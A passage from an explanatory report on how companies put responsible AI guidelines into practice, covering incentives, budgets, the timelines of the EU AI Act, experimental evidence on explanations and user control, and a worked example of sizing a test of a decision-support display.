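This mismatch dates back to at least late 2019, when Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020). Twenty-one of the interviewees were in the United States. Eleven did this work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and 14 did it alone instead of in a team. Volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews. Interviewees most often said that their employers judged them on work that brought in revenue. Because the researchers recruited people already active in the field, the proportion of volunteers in their sample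 is weak evidence of how common volunteering was across the industry, and some companies have since created paid posts for this work.

Targets also favour whatever a company can easily count. One former intern interviewed by Ali and colleagues had worked at a company whose income depended on keeping people on its platform. The intern had to find proof that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it, but never saw strong enough evidence. When other interviewees recommended fairness tools to engineers, the engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, and often there was no agreed answer.

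Design guidelines have some advantage here, because a team can count how often people complete a task or correct a mistake. But the team gets those results after the launch, when it may have a new manager. Ali and colleagues identified frequent reorganisations as the third main obstacle, after launches and targets. The intern had three bosses in three months. A designer who has persuaded one manager to test explanations in the next release may then have to persuade another.

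The survey by Smith and colleagues suggests that incentives are only part of the difficulty. While 37% of respondents named a lack of incentives as a challenge, 77% named a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like. The 77% figure is somewhat uncertain, because 27% of respondents ticked "none" and the two add up to 104%. Either some people ticked both or one of the figures is wrong.

Smith and colleagues also compared respondents' working conditions with eight practices they reported, such as protecting private data and testing for bias. Where leaders were committed to responsible AI, the odds that a respondent reported a given practice were between 1.9 and 4.4 times as high. A company policy on generative AI went with about 14 times the odds of adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The paper's summary calls this "up to fourteen times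 more likely", but odds and probability are different things:

odds = probability ÷ (1 − probability)

If 3% of people without such a policy do adversarial testing, their odds of doing it are 0.03 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.031. Multiplying by 14.4 gives odds of about 0.45 for people with a policy, or a probability of about 31%. That is about ten times the starting share, and the multiple would be even smaller if the starting share were higher.

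Clear incentives were associated with six of the eight practices. The exceptions were protecting private data and making systems transparent, for example by documenting them, both of which a product manager can do without asking for anyone else's time. People may plausibly need more backing for work that requires colleagues and a budget. However, each respondent described both their employer and their own conduct, at a single point in time. A company that takes responsibility seriously may reward such work and also do more of it for other reasons, so the survey can't show that changing the rewards would change what people do. Only about half the respondents described themselves as product managers, and people who only used a chatbot at work could take part. Google funded the study.

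### Who pays for research with users

Deng and colleagues report that responsible AI staff often work within the budget of the product team or the model's developers. In two studies from 2024 and 2025, staff wanted outside experts to help evaluate a model, but the experts' schedules did not match the project's and there was too little money to recruit them. Companies that want to learn about harm to users tend to rely on existing UX research and customer support, which they set up for other purposes.

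Some of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed tried to persuade product teams to use their own project budgets for work such as relabelling a data set. These accounts concern experts and data more than ordinary user tests, but a designer who wants to try an explanation on customers probably has to ask the same product manager for money.

The product team may have a good reason to refuse a test even if it would benefit the company. Suppose a test of the railway's chatbot costs £15,000 and delays the launch by three weeks, but would reveal a fault that otherwise causes 400 calls a month to customer service, at £12 each. Those calls cost £57,600 over a year, so the test would save the company £42,600. But the product team pays for the test and misses its date, while customer service pays for the calls. The team therefore does better on its own budget and deadline without the test. A manager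 responsible for both departments would have to approve the test, or move money from customer service to the product team.

### The people who object

Where nobody has formal authority, the work depends on persuasive employees, whom Ali and colleagues call "ethics entrepreneurs". One said they rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help make "a better product". Another found out which team member had the most influence before presenting any results. These tactics often worked with teams that were already interested. Interviewees sometimes gave up on indifferent teams, although those teams may have needed the advice most.

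Arguing loudly for slowing a product down was "a risky thing to do", one interviewee said. Another had started a company's AI ethics work but left, expecting to have to report a serious problem just before a launch, with no protection. Several said the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups, who often cared most about the work because they had experienced discrimination themselves. Rakova and colleagues also noticed signs of stress in their interviews. Some of their interviewees had left their organisations by October 2020, though the paper gives no reasons.

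These interviews show that some employees felt exposed, but not how many. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the worst cases may be missing. But people content in their jobs may also have had less reason to talk.

It is much safer for a designer to ask for an "undo" button than to say that a product discriminates. But the designer still relies on goodwill, so whether a guideline reaches the product may depend on who is on the team at the time.

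### Start-ups and large companies

Deng and colleagues conclude that start-ups find it harder than large technology companies to support responsible AI work, and cite six papers. In one of these, Crockett and colleagues (2021) found that people in small businesses and start-ups saw the value of testing for bias and explaining their models, but had little time for either while their company was struggling to survive. Large companies are more likely to have a dedicated responsible AI team.

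A dedicated team helps only if product teams know about it. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at very large technology companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Six replies from personal contacts are very weak evidence, but they fit the other interviews. A director at one large company said there had been no need to consult its fairness team, because the company was "well-managed" and such issues rarely surfaced. Academics had repeatedly criticised racial bias in that company's algorithms.

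Small companies have an advantage too, since a founder can postpone a launch without going through several departments. Smith and colleagues cite a 2022 study of German start-ups in which ethical practices succeeded when staff treated them as a shared responsibility and made decisions as a group, as many German companies do. A start-up may therefore mainly need money and staff, while a large company may already have both but still lack someone with authority who sees the problem as their job.

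### What Google reports about itself

Companies' own accounts are more reassuring. Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, describes the company's responsible AI approach as "now fully embedded with our product development and research lifecycles". Experts review AI launches, and a forum at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, approves the release of models. Applications go through a central risk review and other launch forums. One of Google's testing teams completed more than 350 exercises in 2025 that tried to provoke harmful behaviour.

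This does not necessarily contradict what employees have told researchers. The interviews by Rakova and colleagues and by Ali and colleagues took place years earlier, and neither paper identifies the interviewees' employers. A company can also review every launch and still promote the people who launch the most. The reviews Google describes mainly cover safety and misuse, so a product with a confusing explanation or no easy way to correct mistakes might well pass them.

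The report is good evidence that Google has these procedures, but weaker evidence of how they work under pressure, because Google chose what to include. Figures on how many launches reviewers postponed, and for how long, would be better evidence of that than the number of exercises.

The most useful parts describe features that outsiders can check. Google says that the AI agent in its Chrome browser needs a person's confirmation before it pays for something, posts on social media or uses a password. Anyone with access to the agent can test this. If it works as described, the product follows the advice to keep users in control, whatever the reason.

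### Customers and reputation

Outside pressure can change what a company considers urgent. Deng and colleagues describe two studies, from 2024 and 2025, in which work on explaining AI gained support once customers had visibly asked for more transparency. Such requests let product managers justify this work under existing targets, since a feature that wins a contract counts as a success.

Customer demand works best for customers who can negotiate. A hospital buying a diagnostic tool can require explanations in the contract, but a passenger using the railway's chatbot can only complain or go elsewhere. When the buyer and the user are different people, customer demand may also make the product less suited to users' needs, as with the Finnish companies whose clients spoke on users' behalf.

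Bad publicity was the most common reason for action in the interviews by Rakova and colleagues. Some employees deliberately raised the possibility in meetings, asking, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?" (ProPublica is an investigative news organisation). One employee took screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and sent them to influential colleagues.

A company that acts out of fear of bad publicity will concentrate on failures that could make headlines. Few journalists would report that a film app ignores its users' corrections. Deng and colleagues also cite studies in which companies adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, without dealing with the harm. Fear of bad publicity can persuade a manager to pay for a test, but the manager may lose interest once the news coverage ends.

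### What the EU AI Act requires in December 2026

Law applies even when customers and journalists take no interest. The European Union's AI Act sets different duties for different levels of risk, and some of them resemble design guidelines. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and changed its timetable. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official text with a summary.

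| What the Act requires | Which systems | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | Chatbots and other systems that interact directly with people | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated sound, images, video and text so that software can recognise it | Generative systems | In force since 2 August for new systems, and since 2 December for those already on the market |
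| Tell the organisation using the system what it can do and how accurate it is | High-risk systems | Delayed until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as medical devices |
| Let the people in charge understand the system's output, overrule it and stop the system | High-risk systems | Delayed until the same dates |

Daws (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force* that the first two duties come from Article 50, which applies to companies that provide or use AI systems. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) gives the two dates for marking generated content. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms the delay to December 2027, and Leaseurope, a trade federation for leasing companies, gives the later date for systems built into products. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates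 people's credit among the high-risk uses.

Five of the 12 Finnish companies described earlier deliberately hid the AI from users in many situations. Under the duties now in force, a company that did this with a chatbot would break the law unless it was obvious that customers were talking to a machine. Article 50 has also affected Anthropic's Claude models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Anthropic explained in August how it would mark text written by these models.

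But these duties cover only a small part of what the guidelines recommend. The railway could comply with the first duty by displaying "You are chatting with an AI", without explaining what the chatbot can do or how often it is wrong. Microsoft's first two guidelines recommend explaining both. The Act's closest equivalent applies only to high-risk systems, and the information goes to the organisation using the system. An employer would learn how accurate its CV software is, but a job applicant might not.

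The delayed duties include human oversight, the one closest to the guidelines on user control. Makers of stand-alone high-risk systems had been working towards August 2026 and now have 16 more months. Some will use the time to test their controls properly, while others may move the staff to a product with an earlier deadline.

### Preparing for laws that do not yet apply

A law can influence companies before it takes effect. Many of the papers reviewed by Deng and colleagues describe companies writing internal policies, creating specialist roles and setting up reviews because they expected regulation. Employees also cited future laws when arguing for ethics work, since a manager who regards ethics as optional may still pay to avoid a fine. This worked best in companies that already had strong legal and compliance departments.

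It is hard to say how much of the change was due to expected regulation. In a 2025 study of German practitioners, companies had formal requirements for explaining their models, and participants attributed these to a combination of legal duties, clients' demands, risk management and internal ethics policies. Generative AI also became a public issue while companies were preparing for the AI Act. Interviews can show that managers took the law into account, but not what they would have done without it.

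Several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had another reason for wanting regulation, which was that it would set clear standards. With a legal threshold, engineers would know what score to reach. Some also worried about rules that treated every product alike, such as a requirement for all platforms to collect users' demographic data.

### Procedures that leave the product unchanged

Companies can respond to a law by creating committees, forms and job titles while building the same products as before. Legal scholars call this symbolic compliance. Deng and colleagues describe how Lauren Edelman found it in companies' responses to American laws against discrimination at work. The laws were vague, so companies set up personnel procedures to show that they were making an effort. Courts then accepted the procedures as evidence of good conduct, even where companies had not changed how they treated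 employees. Ari Waldman later described a similar pattern in privacy.

Formal requirements may do little to change how organisations develop AI, and the problem goes beyond treating checklists as box-ticking. Three studies cited by Deng and colleagues looked at fields such as finance, recruitment and healthcare, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied. Organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely gave staff the expertise to do it. Audits can also have little effect. In a 2022 survey cited by Ali and colleagues, 80% of auditors of algorithms said that they had made recommendations that clients did not carry out. The figure doesn't show that most advice goes unused, because a single ignored recommendation would be enough for an auditor to be counted.

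Formal procedures may at least set a minimum standard. Ali and colleagues interviewed a few people whose companies required an impact assessment at the start of development and sent sensitive cases to a committee. They mostly approved of this process because it caught problems that an inexperienced team might have missed. Other interviewees did not expect a form alone to fix anything, but thought it could bring in an expert who would question the team further.

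Deng and colleagues propose that regulators require a company to justify its trade-offs and show what it did about each risk it found, as well as checking that it assessed its risks. The railway would then have to explain why it launched a chatbot that misunderstood some passengers, not just submit a completed form. A company could still invent good reasons afterwards, so dated records of the decision would matter.

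Research on privacy suggests that making the law more precise could backfire. Rakova and colleagues cite work by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who found that vague privacy rules made companies rely on their own privacy experts and so gave those experts more power. A detailed list of duties might have let managers complete the list and ignore the experts. Edelman's findings suggest the opposite. Vague rules may therefore work only where a company's experts have enough authority to interpret them strictly.

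Rakova and colleagues also addressed authority in a workshop at a machine learning conference, with 13 groups of four to six people. The participants attended because they cared about responsible AI, and several groups wanted employees, internal committees, investors and board members all to be able to stop an AI system without being overruled for other reasons. A product manager might object that so many vetoes could let a weak argument block a useful product. A narrower version would let one review board delay a launch until the team has dealt with a specific fault. Deng and colleagues report that such boards are still rare and often lack clear authority or a place in the development process.

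## Whether following the guidelines improves products

A team that ignores a guideline makes a mistake only if following it would have helped the product's users. If showing a confidence level doesn't change what people decide, for example, a team is right to spend its time fixing the model's errors instead. The Guidebook's users found it hard to measure how the advice had affected their own products, so most of the evidence comes from researchers, who have tested explanations many times but have hardly tested some of the other guidelines.

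### What practitioners checked in 2019

Microsoft describes the guidelines by Amershi and colleagues as "evidence-based best practices". The evidence includes the earlier research the guidelines draw on and a test that Amershi and colleagues ran before publication. They asked 49 practitioners, mostly researchers, designers and design interns, to look for each guideline in a product they already knew. There were 20 products, two from each of ten categories such as email, navigation and voice assistants. Participants decided whether each guideline applied and, if so, gave examples of the product following or breaking it.

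Participants produced 785 usable answers. The product followed the guideline in 313, broke it in 277, and fell in between in 89. The guideline did not apply in the other 106. Participants found examples of nearly every guideline in every product category, which is good evidence that the guidelines are relevant to many kinds of product. Explanations were among the features most often missing. The payment rose from $50 to as much as $70 for examples with screenshots, which may have raised the count a little.

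The test also improved the guidelines' wording. Participants found the guidelines on social norms and stereotypes the least clear, and in 56 cases they mistook one guideline for another. Amershi and colleagues rewrote nine guidelines and showed both versions to 11 experts, who preferred the new wording for eight of them. Five of the experts still found it hard to tell the first two guidelines apart.

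None of this measures whether the guidelines help users. The researchers chose the products from lists of the most popular apps and websites, so participants found 277 violations in products that were already very successful. Those products might have been better without the violations, or the violations might not have mattered. The method also favoured advice that is visible on a screen. For example, the researchers dropped a draft guideline about being especially cautious at the beginning because they found no examples of it in any interface, although they considered it important for the model.

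### Rating products that exist only on paper

In *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) asked ordinary users instead. In a factorial survey, people read short descriptions in which the researchers vary certain details, then answer the same questions about each version. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, including Saleema Amershi, who had led the 2019 study.

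Each of the 18 guidelines had its own survey, with 72 to 74 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant read about two invented products, Kelso and Ione, which were identical except that one followed the guideline and the other broke it. Some participants read that both products worked well most of the time, and the others read that both worked well only sometimes. Participants rated each product for qualities such as trust, usefulness and feeling in control, then chose one.

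Two of the surveys failed because participants did not notice the intended difference. In the other 16, which had 1,043 attentive participants, 87% preferred the product that followed the guideline. The table shows some of the results. The effect size is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from following or breaking the guideline. Li and colleagues call it small from 0.02, medium from 0.13 and large from 0.26.

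| Guideline | What the better-behaved product did | Preferred it | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain why it acted as it did | Offered an explanation of the charts it suggested | 98% | Medium for trust (0.14) |
| Be easy to call up | Had a button for requesting slide layouts | 97% | Medium for feeling productive (0.23) |
| Avoid unfair stereotypes | Included women and people of colour in pictures of doctors and chief executives | 94% | Large for trust (0.30) |
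| Be easy to correct | Let users edit a suggested layout | 93% | Large for feeling in control (0.32) |
| Show what the system can do | Listed what a presentation coach would comment on | 86% | None that was statistically significant |
| Respect social norms | Suggested corrections politely | 74% | Small for feeling secure (0.02) |
| Show relevant information | Explained acronyms as the user's workplace uses them | 61% | None of any size |

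The last result, 40 people out of 66, could easily be due to chance. Some of the other 26 did not want software to narrow their options, and a few worried about what the software would read to find the right definition. Of the 18 people who preferred the blunt writing assistant to the polite one, 13 liked its tone, and some took the bluntness as a sign of confidence.

The comparison favours the guidelines. In several surveys, the product that broke the guideline simply lacked a button that the other one had, and including the button involved no trade-off, whereas a real team has to choose between the button and something else it could build in the same time. Participants also read about both products together, which made the difference easier to notice than it would be for someone using only one. All the products were office software, and 82% of participants supported the development of AI.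 Li and colleagues warn against ranking the guidelines by these results, because each survey described a different feature.

Even the near-unanimous vote for explanations has a worrying side. People trusted the product more when its description said that an explanation was available, even though the description did not include one.

One of the failed surveys tested the guideline on making clear how well a system works by showing "Here are designs you might like" in one product and "Here are designs you will like" in the other. Of 60 participants, 22 could not tell the two apart, and another 20 noticed the changed word but did not take it as a sign of how well the product worked. In the 2019 test, a practitioner had recorded a music app's "we think you'll like" as a clear application of the same guideline. An expert can therefore judge that a product follows a guideline even if most of its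 users would miss the message.

### Explanations that people like

To see whether an explanation helps, researchers need to check whether it leads people to accept more of the AI's correct suggestions and fewer of its incorrect ones. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting AI suggestions even when they are incorrect. People also often reject correct suggestions. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong.

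Several recent experiments found that explanations made little difference to decisions. Users of a prototype for scheduling nurses' shifts welcomed its explanations and looked at them, but the explanations did not change how much of its advice they accepted, according to *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026). In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), a written rationale had no detectable effect on how closely 400 people followed AI advice about investing a pension.

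A small experiment can also miss a real effect. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions with AI advice. They agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without explanations of its fairness and 56.6% with them. With so few people, the results are compatible with anything from a rise in agreement of about 2 percentage points to a fall of nearly 7.

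Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, but their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. If the AI was that accurate on these questions, participants would have scored far higher by always accepting its answer.

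The effect depends partly on what users already know. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several kinds of explanation for a language model's answers. People who could solve a problem themselves needed none. People who knew something about the problem but were unsure of themselves were the most likely to accept a wrong answer if it came with a short summary of the model's reasoning. Seeing points for and against the answer helped them most; they performed better and were fooled less often. People with no idea how to solve the problem did better with any explanation than with the answer alone.

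Explanations appear to help most when they make an answer easier to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites research in which explanations prevented blind acceptance only if they made checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment on answering questions with an AI partner, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. The banking app's message about a new account is easy to check because customers know whether they have paid someone before. An investment rationale is much harder for a pension saver to check.

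### Sources and signs of doubt

People may trust a link to a source without opening it, even though the link should make checking easier. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI-written answers from Google's search engine to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. Links raised people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them, and broken or invented links did so just as much as real ones. By contrast, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large experiment in which sources were associated with less reliance on wrong answers, while explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers.

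Both results can be true, because Li and Aral measured trust, while the other experiment measured whether people relied on answers known to be right or wrong. But a team can't assume that adding links will make its users careful. The railway that links its chatbot's answers to the refund policy should at least make sure the links work and support the answers.

Li and Aral also tested highlighting that showed the AI's confidence, with green for high and orange for low. The highlighting lowered trust even when some passages were green, although less than when all of it was orange. Lower trust is an improvement only if the answer is wrong, and trust ratings alone don't show which errors people would have avoided.

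The wording of an AI's answers also matters. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* describes an experiment in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, though the effect depended on the phrase. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated explanations of the AI's uncertainty as more helpful than no explanation, but some found them contradictory and confusing.

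*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) tested an AI that withholds advice when it is unsure, an idea related to Microsoft's tenth guideline. The advice it still gives should be more reliable, so people have reason to accept more of it. People with high perceived expertise did accept more, but those with low perceived expertise accepted less, although they may have needed the advice more.

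Google expects honesty about errors to have long-term benefits, which can't be tested in a single session. *Missing Pieces* (2024) followed drivers who find work through apps as they used a decision aid on the job. Before using it, drivers whose tool gave estimates as ranges trusted it more than a comparison group did (4.18 against 3.34 on average). During and after use, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Some drivers dropped out, which makes the later scores harder to interpret.

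### User control and tests in real products

There is less direct evidence on user control. People in the survey by Li and colleagues clearly wanted to edit and dismiss suggestions, but that doesn't show that these controls lead to better decisions. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI-assisted house hunting, cites a finding that people who challenged AI suggestions felt more confident in their decisions, and concludes that controls for overruling the AI improve confidence.

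The causation could also run the other way, since confident people may be more willing to disagree with an AI. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, participants' odds of adopting an AI answer that conflicted with their own were about 42% lower for each extra point of initial confidence. To measure the control's effect, a company would have to give it to randomly chosen users and withhold it from others.

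Companies can run such experiments on their own products, but outsiders usually can't. Li and Aral point out that only search companies can test designs on real searches, and they think the companies are unlikely to publish the results. A field experiment at Alibaba shows how much data a large company can collect. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports that the company randomly assigned 302 of 647 customer service workers to supervise an AI agent that handled some of their chats. The workers in the experiment dealt with 680,676 chats in 17 days. But the company introduced a whole new system, so comparing the two groups doesn't show what any single display or control contributed.

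*A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing one piece of the guidelines, Google's advice to choose carefully what counts as success for a model. It reports two experiments run with the French public employment service, on 18,947 and 30,973 job seekers. Each person received a list of vacancies from a randomly chosen algorithm. One algorithm ranked jobs by how well they fitted what the person had asked for, and another by the predicted chance of being hired. Their rankings differed widely, and on average the second algorithm's top job came 2,027th in the first one's list.

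Bied and colleagues argue that clicks, applications and hires are each an incomplete measure of benefit, because a good recommendation is for a job that the person both wants and can get. Job seekers responded better to lists that combined both criteria. However, an algorithm trained to predict applications came fairly close to the best possible ranking by their measure of benefit, so in this case behaviour was a reasonable guide. Their measure is itself an estimate from a model of job searching, not a record of how people's lives turned out.

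### What developers and users care about

A guideline can work as intended and still address something users care little about. In *Where is the human in human-centered AI?*, Bingley, Curtis and colleagues (2023) asked 75 AI developers and 130 users open questions and sorted the answers by theme. The developers were concerned with ethics, privacy and security, much as guidelines for human-centred AI recommend, a perspective the researchers call "avoidance of harm".

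Users' good experiences had more to do with how well AI worked and what it did for their lives with other people. The Digital Psychology blog post *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* quotes a parent who found Siri helpful because "I often have my hands full". Users were also more concerned about being understood by AI than about understanding it, yet the guidelines devote a lot of space to explanations.

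The survey doesn't rule out that users need privacy or explanations. People asked about good experiences are unlikely to mention a data leak that never happened, and developers are responsible for problems that users seldom see. The answers also date from 2022 or earlier, before most people had used a chatbot that could hold a long conversation.

Some of Microsoft's guidelines concern understanding the user, such as learning from behaviour and showing information that suits the task. In the survey by Li and colleagues, these were among the guidelines that raised privacy concerns. Users seem to want to be understood, but some object to the tracking this requires, so a team needs to find out how much tracking its own users will accept.

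### What this means for the guidelines

A team hardly needs an experiment before adding a button to dismiss or correct a suggestion, because the button is usually easy to build, people want it, and it is unlikely to mislead anyone. Explanations and confidence displays need more caution, because a bad one can lead people to accept a wrong answer or reject a right one. A team that leaves out a confidence display after testing shows it doesn't help has used the guidance better than a team that adds one without testing.

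Microsoft's eleventh guideline requires only that users can access an explanation of the system's behaviour, so a product can meet it with an explanation that makes errors more convincing. If the guideline also stated a purpose, such as helping users notice mistakes, product teams would know what to test.

Publishers could also say which users a feature has helped. In the experiments on reasoning summaries and on withheld advice, the effect depended on people's expertise, which an average can hide. Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021) made a similar point about cognitive styles in *Diverse Humans and Human-AI Interaction*. They split data from 1,016 people by characteristics such as attitude to risk, because designers who don't know how users' experiences differ can't serve them equally well.

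### Measuring the effect of one display

Suppose the railway's refund staff use a model that suggests whether to pay each claim. One suggestion in ten is wrong, and staff accept 60% of the wrong ones. A designer hopes to cut that figure to 45% by showing the relevant sentence of the refund policy beside each suggestion.

The team first decides how much risk of a misleading result it will tolerate. With the usual 5% significance level, a display that does nothing has a 5% chance of appearing to have an effect. With 80% power, a display that works as well as hoped has an 80% chance of passing the test. These choices supply the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the number of wrong suggestions needed in each group:

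n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.60 − 0.45)² ≈ 170

The team needs about 170 wrong suggestions per group, and only one suggestion in ten is wrong, so each group has to handle about 1,700 suggestions. If the model improves until one in a hundred is wrong, each group has to handle about 17,000. A smaller effect also requires a larger sample. If the display cuts acceptance only to 52.5%, the team needs about 680 wrong suggestions per group.

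The formula assumes that the decisions are independent, but one careless employee may accept every wrong suggestion. If each employee sees 50 suggestions, five of them wrong, and the correlation between the same person's decisions is 0.2, the team needs 1.8 times as many wrong suggestions. That is about 306 per group, which requires 62 employees per group.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) lists several ways to assign the display at random, including by decision, by person and by group of people. Assigning it by decision would need fewer staff, but someone who learns the policy from the display on one claim may remember it on the next claim without the display. Assigning it by person avoids this unless colleagues discuss the policy, in which case the railway could assign it by office.

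Someone also has to establish which suggestions were wrong. An experienced colleague who decided all 6,200 claims again without seeing the suggestions, at three minutes each, would need 310 hours. This is hard to justify with a launch date approaching, so a team may prefer to measure something it already records, such as how often staff accept suggestions. The table shows why the acceptance rate can mislead. It assumes that staff who reject a right suggestion decide wrongly, and that those who reject a wrong one decide correctly.

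| Per 1,000 suggestions | Old display | New display that works | New display that makes staff wary of everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 100 | 60 | 45 | 60 |
| Right suggestions rejected, out of 900 | 90 | 90 | 105 |
| All suggestions accepted | 870 | 855 | 855 |
| Wrong decisions | 150 | 135 | 165 |

Both new displays lower overall acceptance from 87% to 85.5%, but one prevents 15 wrong decisions and the other causes 15. The team would also need about 8,300 suggestions per group to detect such a small change in overall acceptance.

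Satisfaction also might not reflect the effect because an employee who accepts a wrong suggestion usually doesn't find out, so few will notice that they now make slightly fewer mistakes. They will notice the extra sentence to read on every claim. The display could therefore reduce errors while satisfaction falls. By contrast, users welcomed the nurse-scheduling explanations but made much the same decisions as before.

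Engagement alone is no better as a measure. *Measuring What Matters* recommends recording how often people open explanations, and treats low use combined with high acceptance as a sign that people accept suggestions without checking them. That may be the reason, but staff who know the policy well could also accept correct suggestions without reading the explanations. A rise in use might mean that the display is useful or that it is confusing. Saleema Amershi says in Stanford HAI's *How do we design and develop human centered AI* that designing for human-centred AI requires human-centred metrics.

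A test that measures how many errors a display prevents also needs to measure how often staff accept right suggestions. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), an experiment on people's concern for their image, one group followed AI recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often than the other and gave fewer correct answers. If the railway's staff accepted 88% of right suggestions instead of 90%, they would reject 18 more right ones per 1,000 suggestions made, which could outweigh the 15 errors the display prevents. Detecting that two-point fall would take about 3,800 right suggestions per group, more than the test would provide even with 62 employees in each group.
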